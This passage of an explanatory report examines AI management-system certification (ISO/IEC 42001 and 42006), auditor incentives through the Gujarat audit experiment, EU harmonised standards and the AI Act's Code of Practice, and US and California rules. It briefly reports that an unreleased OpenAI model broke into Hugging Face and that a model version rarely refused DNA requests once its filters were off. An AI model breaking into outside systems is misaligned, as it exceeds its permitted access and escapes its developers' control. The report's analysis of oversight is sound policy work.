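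ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't give auditors a right to see everything. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the developer will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier thinks it can't do an adequate audit without that material, it must tell the developer that the audit can't take place until they agree on access. The audit report goes to the developer, and the certifier generally needs the developer's consent to show it to anyone else. Outsiders can normally find out only whether a certificate is valid and what it covers.

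### Who checks the certifier

An accreditation body checks that certifiers are competent and impartial, and its staff may watch an audit. In the United States, the best-known one for management systems is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), which ANSI wholly owns. ANAB began accrediting ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers in January 2024, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the board's requirements.

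The first certificates came before those rules were final. ISO/IEC 42006 came out 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2025) reported that Canada's accreditation body used a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 to accredit its first certifier.

Accreditation bodies from other countries regularly evaluate ANAB and accompany its assessors on some visits, according to ANAB's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Bodies that pass can join recognition arrangements, whose members must accept certificates from one another's certifiers. IAF ran one of these arrangements until it closed on 1 January 2026. A notice added to IAF's *ANAB Acquires Laboratory Accreditation Bureau* (2017) directs readers to a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

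ANAB is funded by fees for its services. The developer pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body. A certifier can also choose among accreditation bodies or, because accreditation is voluntary, go without it.

### Which developers hold certificates

Several large AI developers have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, mostly for products they sell to businesses.

| Company | What the certificate covers | Who issued it |
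|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Schellman, which ANAB accredits |
| Anthropic | Its "AI management system"; the announcement names no products | Schellman |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Google's summary names no certifier |
| IBM | Granite language models | Schellman |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Mastermind, which the International Accreditation Service accredits |
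| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Microsoft's overview names no certifier |

The Amazon entries come from AWS, whose certificate dates from November 2024, and from its *ISO 42001 FAQs*. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* gives Google's scope, and Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* gives IBM's. Microsoft announced the Azure certificate, and its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* covers the company's office products.

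OpenAI doesn't list an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The matrix in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, includes security and privacy audits of its business products but no audit of its AI management. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) mentions ISO/IEC 42001 among several standards, but that mention doesn't commit xAI to an audit.

Microsoft's Azure certificate covers the service through which it sells OpenAI's models. A hospital that uses one of these models through Azure is therefore using a certified service, but it wouldn't be if it bought the same model directly from OpenAI. The model is no safer through Azure, because the certificate concerns how Microsoft runs its service and presumably not how OpenAI trained the model.

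Most of these scopes leave out whatever a company is still developing. The unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 wasn't a product, so a certificate with a scope like Google's or Amazon's would probably not have covered it.

#### What Anthropic's certificate vouches for

A developer's announcement of a certificate is easy to overinterpret. In January 2025 Anthropic (2025) described its own as "independent validation" that it had implemented a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks. The key elements listed in the announcement are policies for responsible development, testing and monitoring, information for users, and clear responsibilities. Schellman vouched only that Anthropic had a management system and that the system met the standard.

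Anthropic describes the testing as "rigorous", but under ISO/IEC 42001 the company sets its own criteria, and Schellman could certify its management system without itself testing a model.

In the announcement, Anthropic also describes its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as existing work that the certificate builds on. It doesn't say whether Schellman checked the policy's capability thresholds, which models the auditors looked at, how long they spent or what problems they found. Anthropic put the certificate itself on its Trust Center, a website for customers. A later entry in a public register, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), doesn't give the scope either.

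Schellman also sees the standard as narrow in scope. Manimbo (2026), who runs Schellman's ISO and AI services, explains in *Understanding ISO 42001* that it doesn't regulate what AI systems produce or require particular technical approaches.

Some certifiers put a warning on the certificate. When EY CertifyPoint (2026) certified Google's cloud business to a quality management standard, it wrote that the certificate was "not meant to express any form of assurance" on the organisation's performance, because the auditors had only looked at samples. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must carry a narrower warning that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products, processes or services.

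### Auditing a company and testing a model

A technical evaluation, unlike a management system audit, tests what a particular model can do and how well its safeguards work.

| | Management system audit | Technical evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Staff, documents and records, and source code or data if the certifier can't do without them | The model, ideally including a version with its filters off |
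| Skills | Auditing, risk management and general knowledge of AI | Drawing out a model's abilities, and expertise in the danger, such as virology |
| Duration | Under three months for IBM's whole certification, then yearly visits | A short time for a set of questions, much longer for a trial with novices |
| Findings | Requirements the company failed to meet | Test scores, refusal rates and ways around the safeguards |

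SecureBio found that the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused the DNA requests once its outer filters were off. A management system auditor would probably not discover this. She could ask whether the developer had a procedure for testing refusals and whether staff had followed it, and if the records were in order she would move on.

But SecureBio's tests couldn't have shown whether anyone at OpenAI had the authority to delay a release, or whether staff read reports of earlier incidents. An auditor can find that out by interviewing staff for an afternoon. A developer could pass the tests and fail the audit, or the reverse, so a customer worried about catastrophic risk would want both.

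### Who the auditors are

ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each auditor needs education or training equivalent to a university degree, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of training that includes auditing AI management systems, and recent experience of at least ten audit days or three audits of management systems. Until the end of 2027, a team leader without experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits can count three information security audits instead.

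A data protection officer who had worked for a year on a customer-service chatbot could meet the requirement for AI experience. That may be enough to audit a shop that uses such a chatbot, but it is very little preparation for judging whether a frontier developer has tested its models properly for biological risks.

The audit team as a whole must know the technologies and uses within the scope, and it can bring in technical experts. A certifier could therefore bring a virologist to the audit of a frontier developer, but she couldn't act as an auditor, and an auditor would have to accompany her. ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't specifically require knowledge of biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so the certifier decides whether the team needs such experts.

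Individual auditors can also earn certificates. TRECCERT, a company that certifies people, announced that ANAB had accredited its programme for ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors. This certificate is likewise a qualification in auditing management systems.

People who test frontier models have no equivalent accreditation scheme, and SecureBio itself judges whether its reports meet the AEF-1 rules. Demand for auditors will probably grow soon, because the companies that signed the White House accord are to hire some by 31 December and Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028.

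AI evaluators' skills could be checked in the same way as those of ordinary testing laboratories. ANAB requires the laboratories it accredits to take part every year in proficiency tests or comparisons with other laboratories, which show whether they get the right results on the same samples. Several AI evaluators could likewise test the same version of a model in the same way. If one found that the model gave novices a lot of help and another found that it gave almost none, a developer choosing between the evaluators would know that at least one had a poor method.

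### Certifying a company whose models keep changing

A developer that releases a new model every two months will release 18 during the life of a three-year certificate, but the auditors may come back only three times, for two surveillance audits and the recertification. The developer could release and retire some models without an auditor ever looking at their test records.

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can last this long because they concern a company's procedures, which change more slowly than models. The developer must tell its certifier without delay about anything that could affect whether the management system still meets the standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1 includes new owners, new managers and major changes to processes among its examples, but not new products, so a developer could release a far more capable model without telling its certifier, as long as its procedures stayed much the same.

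A procedure that suits one model may not suit the next. A company might ask two biologists to question each new model for a day, which could be enough for a weak model but far too little for one that outperforms the biologists. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the developer to repeat its risk assessment after significant changes, but an auditor may not see the new assessment until months after the model is released.

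ISO/IEC 42006 already requires a certifier to adapt its surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems and to justify the programme it chooses. Under that rule, a certifier could schedule an extra visit whenever a model reached a capability threshold. But extra visits would cost the developer more, and the developer could look for a certifier that asked for fewer.

### When the firm pays its auditor

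The rules on impartiality mostly concern a certifier's other business. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits. It can point out room for improvement but can't recommend specific solutions. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires it to show that financial pressure doesn't compromise its judgement.

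The company being audited still pays for the audit, so a certifier that finds too many problems may lose the client, and often other work too. Gauthier and Leist describe a "trusted, long-term relationship" with Schellman that has helped IBM achieve several compliance objectives. They also report that the audit of Granite found no nonconformities. AWS reported no findings from its first surveillance audit in November 2025.

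We would expect these results if the companies were well run, but also if the auditors were lenient. Certifiers do have reasons to be strict, since they could lose their accreditation and many other clients after a scandal. To learn which incentive is stronger, someone has to check the auditors' findings independently, as four economists did in the Indian state of Gujarat.

#### The Gujarat experiment

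Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor who visits three times a year, measures their emissions and reports to the state pollution board. The scheme looked strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their approval every two years, and they could lose the right to audit if they filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. ISO/IEC 42006 has no comparable limit on how long a certifier can keep a client.

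In practice the scheme worked badly. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, and typical prices were below the cost of taking all the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up their numbers. The pollution board didn't trust the reports and mostly gave them only a cursory review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board. It included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of the plants, chosen at random, went on hiring their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

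- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, which covered the cost of the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

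The researchers also sent technicians to a sample of the plants that still chose their own auditors. At these plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues.

Under the new arrangements, the rate of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups and reported more honestly where the new arrangements applied, so the improvement didn't come from using better auditors.

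Average emissions were also lower in the reformed group, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group about six months after the last audit. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

#### How far it carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. They introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped.

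The finding most relevant to AI is probably that auditors who worked in both groups were less honest when the plant was paying, even though their training was the same. More hours of training under ISO/IEC 42006 might therefore make auditors better at finding problems but no more willing to report them.

Repeat checks would be harder in AI. A technician can take a second reading from the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit. A second evaluator could rerun a test if the developer had kept the same version of the model, but the two evaluators might disagree in good faith about whether it gave novices "meaningful" help. Nobody can pay evaluators for accuracy without a right answer to compare their findings with. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical idea that could help, in which whoever commissions the report secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor notices. A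 regulator could have a developer weaken one safeguard in a test copy of its model, and pay the evaluator more for finding the weakness.

The number of audits matters too. An auditor who falsifies ten readings, each with a 20% chance of a repeat check, has an 89% chance that a technician will repeat at least one. At the same rate, an AI auditor who slants two reports a year would have only a 36% chance of having at least one checked. There are so few frontier developers, however, that a regulator could check every report.

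Random assignment would need a pool of auditors who could all do the work and keep dangerous information secure, and so far there may be only a handful. A central fund would depend on a few very large companies, so auditors might still worry about offending a developer that supplied a third of the money, unless someone else set their fees and assignments.

The reforms in Gujarat also relied on the law. A plant that didn't submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, so it couldn't avoid a strict auditor by skipping the audit. But a developer that disliked the auditor assigned to it for ISO/IEC 42001 could go without a certificate, and OpenAI's business customers already buy its models without one.

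## How European law gives standards legal effect

From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require companies that sell software for ranking job applicants in the European Union to have a quality management system. The Act requires this of providers of high-risk AI systems, which include such software. The companies won't have to follow any particular standard, but following the right one will give them a legal advantage.

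The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. Legislators set "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The EU's earlier digital laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, used a different approach, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*.

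### From a broad duty to a presumption of conformity

Suppose a company in Lyon makes a program that reads and ranks job applications. The AI Act requires the program to have an appropriate level of accuracy. If the program rejects five out of every 100 suitable applicants, the company can't tell from the Act whether that is accurate enough, or whether it has measured the right thing. A harmonised standard is supposed to provide the missing detail. It is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

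The Commission sent its first request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The two bodies gave the work to JTC 21, a joint technical committee on AI set up in June 2021. An engineer from the Lyon company could join the committee through the French standards body. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work and advise on the law, but don't vote or write the standards.

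Once a standard is finished, the European Commission assesses whether it properly covers the legal requirements. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then accept that a company meets the legal duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities.

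The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas. The table shows what each could mean for the Lyon company.

| Area | Article of the AI Act | What the company might have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | It looked for ways the program could harm applicants and dealt with them |
| Data quality | 10 | Its training data did not come mainly from one kind of applicant |
| Record keeping | 12 | The program logs events that could reveal a problem |
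| Information for users | 13 | Employers know what the scores mean and when they are unreliable |
| Human oversight | 14 | A recruiter can understand and overrule a ranking |
| Accuracy | 15 | It measured errors in a suitable way and reported them |
| Robustness | 15 | An unusual page layout doesn't ruin an applicant's score |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Hidden text in an application can't push it to the top |
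| Quality management | 17 | It has procedures and named staff for all of the above |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | It checked the program against the Act before selling it |

The presumption covers only the duties that a cited standard addresses. Suppose an authority suspects that the program ranks women below equally qualified men. If the company had followed a cited standard on data quality, the authority would have to show that the data violated the Act anyway. Following a standard on quality management would not help the company much, because the complaint concerns its data.

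The Lyon company could also use its own methods instead of the standards, but it would then have to explain why those methods satisfy the Act. That might suit Microsoft, but it would be a lot of work for a firm with 20 employees and no lawyer. Following a voluntary standard may be the only practical way for small firms to comply.

Makers of recruitment software can assess their own products. Once a maker is satisfied that its program meets the requirements, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the program in an EU database. A company that sells facial recognition has more to gain from the standards, because it can assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, in full. Otherwise it must pay an outside assessor, known as a notified body.

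### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

CEN can adopt ISO standards as European ones under a long-standing agreement, and the Commission prefers international standards where they fit. But the Commission decided that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system in Article 17 of the AI Act.

The two systems have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on risk, so the Lyon company could decide that faster hiring was worth some harm to applicants it wrongly rejects, and still conform. Article 17 requires a system that ensures the company's products comply with the AI Act, which protects health, safety and fundamental rights. The company can't accept a breach of the Act as it might accept a business risk.

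JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286 (numbered prEN 18286 while in draft). *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes how the draft turned Article 17 into controls on governance, documentation, a system's life cycle and evidence. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse some of its procedures, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity.

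### Why the standards were late

The Commission's first request set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which later moved to August 2025. JTC 21 missed that date too, and Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, reported that adoption had slipped to 2026. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, so companies would have had little or no time to put the standards into practice.

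The delay arose partly because the Commission sent its first request more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, and had to replace it in 2025 with one that matched the final law. JTC 21 was also trying to reach consensus on matters such as how to measure robustness, where engineers have much less experience than with toys or lifts.

Checking the drafts also took time. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft then in progress. The Commission says standards in other fields often reached it with quality problems that led to rejection or further revision, so this early review may have saved time later.

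In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up work on the standards. According to a Longterm Wiki summary of the announcement, the measures let them publish a standard after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual formal vote. The two bodies aimed to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026. They also set up a small group of experts already working on the drafts to finish the six furthest behind.

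These measures have drawbacks. Without the formal vote, national members cannot reject a text that has changed since the enquiry. When a small group does the drafting, most of the committee can only comment on its wording. A faster process may also favour large companies, which can spare staff at short notice.

#### The first standard to get through

EN 18286 was the first of the requested standards to reach the enquiry, and its draft came out on 30 October 2025. The new measures would have allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip the formal vote, but they held one, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to iTeh's standards catalogue. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, contributed from the start.

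CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, and the Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was almost 41 months after the first request. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. It calls EN 18286 the first harmonised standard of its kind, so the other nine areas had no cited standard then.

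The Lyon company can therefore already use EN 18286 to prepare for Article 17. It still has to rely on drafts and its own judgement for the accuracy of its program and the quality of its data. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the subjects the wider set of standards will cover.

The Commission cited EN 18286 a little over three months after its adoption. If JTC 21 finished the remaining standards on 31 December 2026 and the Commission took as long to cite them, the full set would be ready in early April 2027. The Lyon company would then have about eight months to apply it.

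### How the Digital Omnibus moved the dates

EU legislators chose to change the law rather than enforce it without the standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply.

It postponed the duties for systems such as recruitment software by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it postponed them by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

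The Omnibus cites the late standards as one reason for the change, along with delays in the Commission's guidance and in setting up national authorities, so JTC 21 was only partly responsible. But a law that elected legislators had passed took effect later partly because private committees fell behind on a task the EU had given them.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed an even closer link between standards and the law. The duties would have started six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates now in the law. A delay in JTC 21 could then have automatically delayed the duties. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead.

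Fixed dates reduce the benefit of delay but don't remove it. Companies that will have to obey the law can help write the standards, and they save money until its duties apply. An engineer may have a good technical reason to ask for another round of comments, but her employer still benefits from the delay. Legislators have already moved the dates once, so companies may expect them to do it again if the remaining standards are late.

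Some effects of the delay will last beyond 2027. If the Lyon company launches its program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design after 2 December without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but a private employer could use the old program for much longer.

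The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request more standards, which would help makers of products such as medical devices comply with the AI Act and the safety laws for their products at the same time. The requests will go to the European standards bodies, which are still working on the first set of standards.

### If the committee does not deliver

Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write the technical rules itself, as common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, ignore the terms of the request or don't deal adequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject, and none expected within a reasonable period.

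Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. They put more pressure than a harmonised standard does on companies that prefer their own methods, because those companies must show that their methods are at least as good. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping parts of the common specification.

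In principle, this power protects the EU against a committee that stalls or writes a weak standard, but it's hard to use against one that is merely slow. In 2025 JTC 21 had missed its deadline, which satisfied one condition, but it could say that the standards would arrive the following year. Whether a year is a reasonable period is debatable. The Commission would also have needed to write several technical documents quickly, with far fewer specialists than JTC 21 can call on. By July 2026 the Omnibus listed common specifications among the things that were late.

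In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the general rules on European standards, aiming to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications. It would also allow wider use of technical documents from outside the European standards bodies, under certain conditions. Depending on those conditions, an industry consortium's guidance might reach European law more directly.

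### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The standards that JTC 21 is writing cover high-risk systems, so most of what frontier developers do falls outside them. The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, with no harmonised standards to support them.

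The EU filled the gap with a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marta Ziosi, who later led the Oxford comparison of frameworks and standards. More than 1,000 people and organisations contributed. AI companies could comment on the drafts and had their own workshops with the experts, but they had no vote on the text.

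Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

#### What the safety chapter asks for

The safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, and much of it resembles the developers' own frontier safety frameworks. Signatories must write a framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must consider four risks in every case and look for others. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

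As in the developers' own frameworks, a signatory tests its model against criteria it set in advance and adds safeguards. If the remaining risk is unacceptable under those criteria, it must not release the model. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model and explain its decision.

The chapter is stricter about outside assessors than the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, which leaves the choice to developers. Under the Code, signatories must normally use independent external evaluators, unless their model is similar to one already known to be safe or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. They must also report serious incidents within days, with shorter deadlines for the worst harms.

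One of the chapter's ten commitments covers who is responsible for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the work is sound. For example, a board committee might oversee the risks of a new model while the head of the product owns them, a central team monitors them and internal auditors check everyone's work. The people assigned these tasks need enough staff, money, information and computing power to do them.

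However, the company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001 and most frontier frameworks. It must justify those criteria to the AI Office, which can question them. That's more outside scrutiny than the Forum provides, but the Code contains no common limit that the Office can compare the criteria with.

#### How much legal weight the Code has

The duties in the AI Act are binding, but a developer can choose whether to use the Code to meet them. The Commission judged the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, so signatories can rely on it to show that they comply. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show that it complies by other adequate means. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine both signatories and non-signatories for breaking the Act.

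Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. For this reason, the Omnibus describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act, which could have given the Code general validity across the EU. The Commission now only has to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

The Code is supposed to be temporary. Under the AI Act, developers can rely on it until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models is published, and that standard would give them a presumption of conformity. But the Commission's 2025 request and the additional request that the Omnibus requires cover only high-risk systems, so neither gives JTC 21 a mandate to write the Code's replacement.

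If the Commission does ask for a standard, the process would change in the companies' favour. Independent experts had the final say over the Code's wording, whereas in JTC 21 company engineers can help write the text and influence how their national bodies vote. A weaker text could then give developers stronger legal protection than they have now, unless the Commission refused to cite it. The Code could still limit how far the standard departed from it, because the Commission could easily compare the two.

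### Two rulings on who owns the rules

The EU's Court of Justice has twice decided whether harmonised standards are private documents or part of the law. In the first case, a builder, James Elliott Construction, sued the supplier of crushed stone that had swelled beneath a youth centre in Dublin and cracked its floors and walls. The contract called for stone that met a harmonised standard.

In October 2016 the Court ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, even though a private body wrote it. The Court can therefore interpret the standard, as it would a directive. But it held that the presumption of conformity did not determine whether the stone was good enough under Irish sales law. By similar reasoning, the Lyon company might satisfy the authorities by following a cited standard and still lose a contract dispute with an employer.

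The Court pointed to the Commission's close monitoring of how standards bodies carry out its requests. After the ruling, the Commission tightened its checks and moved its citations of harmonised standards from the notices part of the Official Journal to the legislation part.

In the second case, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards bodies sell these documents and claim copyright in them. In March 2024 the Court ruled that the Commission should have released them. It found that the standards were part of EU law, so people needed to be able to read them to know their rights and duties, and that this public interest outweighed the commercial one.

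A job applicant in Lyon should therefore be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission for free. The ruling doesn't prevent standards bodies from selling copies, and the Court didn't decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard.

The ruling matters to ISO and IEC because many European standards repeat their text. If CEN adopts an ISO standard and the Commission cites it, people can ask for free access to text that ISO sells. ISO and IEC have since challenged the Commission in the EU's General Court over the release of such standards. If they lose, they may become less willing to let CEN use their work, and JTC 21 would then have to write more standards from scratch.

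#### Access to the drafting

Neither ruling gives the public a seat in JTC 21 or a right to see who wrote a particular sentence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that technology companies dominate the committee's work. In May 2025 the group asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied that it didn't receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing whom the experts worked for.

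The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It argued that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the public should be able to see who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process closely and check the result. But it described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity and said it has no power over a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. This leaves a gap in accountability, because officials can check whether a standard on data quality covers Article 10 but may not know whether the person who proposed its weakest clause works for a company that would benefit.

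On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman's recommendations aren't binding.

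## How American law, contracts and stock exchange rules give standards force

The European Commission orders the standards it wants, while American agencies usually wait for someone else to write a standard and then decide whether to use it. If INCITS finishes its frontier framework, no developer will have to follow it when it is published. A federal agency, a state attorney general, a judge, a customer, an insurer or a stock exchange could each change that in different ways.

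### Federal rules that name a private standard

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from private consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standards instead must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and rules. OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, defines a consensus body by its openness, balance, due process, appeals process and consensus.

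INCITS works under ANSI's rules, so its framework should qualify. The Frontier Model Forum holds no public vote and hears no appeals, so its reports probably wouldn't. An agency could still use the reports if it thought they were better, but that would go against the government's stated preference.

That preference applies to agencies, not companies, and is weakly enforced. The Circular gives nobody a right to sue, and OMB mostly relies on agencies to report their own departures from it.

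A standard becomes binding on companies when an agency names it in a regulation, a step lawyers call incorporation by reference. Agencies normally have to print their rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, but they can cite a document there instead of reprinting it if the people affected can reasonably obtain it and the Register's director approves. A company that violates the standard then violates the regulation, and the agency enforces it with its usual inspections and fines.

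When an agency adopts a standard, only the edition it names becomes law. When the workplace safety agency OSHA updated its rule on eye protection in 2016, it named the 1989, 2003 and 2010 editions of the safety-glasses standard, although a 2015 edition was already on sale. An employer could buy glasses made to the 2015 edition, but if an inspector objected, the employer had to show that they protected workers at least as well as glasses made to the older editions.

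Freezing the edition makes sense because a private committee could change the law by vote if a rule required "the latest version". Agencies generally have to publish a proposed change to a rule and consider comments before adopting it, and a company shouldn't face a fine under a text that no official has read.

Tying a rule to a dated edition of a standard would be a serious problem in AI. A rule that named the 2028 edition of the INCITS framework would still require the 2028 tests in 2031, unless the agency had repeated the whole rulemaking process. Moving the tests to an appendix that the committee revises more often wouldn't help, because a revised appendix wouldn't bind anyone until the agency adopted it. The agency could name only the parts of the framework that change slowly, but those are also the vaguest.

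No federal agency has general power to set safety rules for frontier models, so for now there is no regulation that could cite a standard for them.

#### Reading the law for free

Public.Resource.Org, the non-profit that won the European case on toy standards, posted standards online that American agencies had incorporated into law. ASTM, a large standards developer, and two other organisations sued it for copyright infringement in 2013. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington held that posting incorporated standards for non-commercial purposes is fair use, which copyright law permits.

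The court didn't decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law, so ASTM can go on selling its documents. The ruling also applies only to standards incorporated into law, so a charity that posted the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 today couldn't rely on the ruling simply because large companies follow the standard.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most direct link between standards and frontier AI in American law. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, these are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

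Each of them must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. The first subject listed in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into the framework.

A developer has to describe how it *approaches* incorporating standards, but the section doesn't name any standard it must adopt. A company could probably comply by writing that it had studied ISO/IEC 42001, borrowed the impact assessment and rejected the rest. It's less clear whether it could comply by writing that it uses no standards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the duty as documenting a developer's "alignment" with national and international standards, which sounds a little stronger than the law's wording.

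California law requires a developer to write, implement and "comply with" its framework, so a promise in the framework becomes a legal duty. If a developer writes, "We test every new model as the INCITS framework requires," and then skips a test, it has broken the law, even though INCITS's framework is voluntary. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

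This gives developers a reason to promise less. It is very hard to show that a company has broken a promise to "take account of leading standards", and much easier if it has committed itself to a precise standard. A developer can also withdraw a promise without anyone's permission by changing its framework, though it must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 17 and a half hours. Companies may worry more about publicity. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, so a case would mean a public argument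 about whether the company had misled people about safety.

#### Whose best practices

The California section doesn't define "industry-consensus best practices". Under OMB's Circular, a consensus body must let outsiders take part and appeal. California's clause has no such condition, so the Forum's technical reports could well count. If they do, the Forum's six member companies can help define the practices they are supposed to consider under state law.

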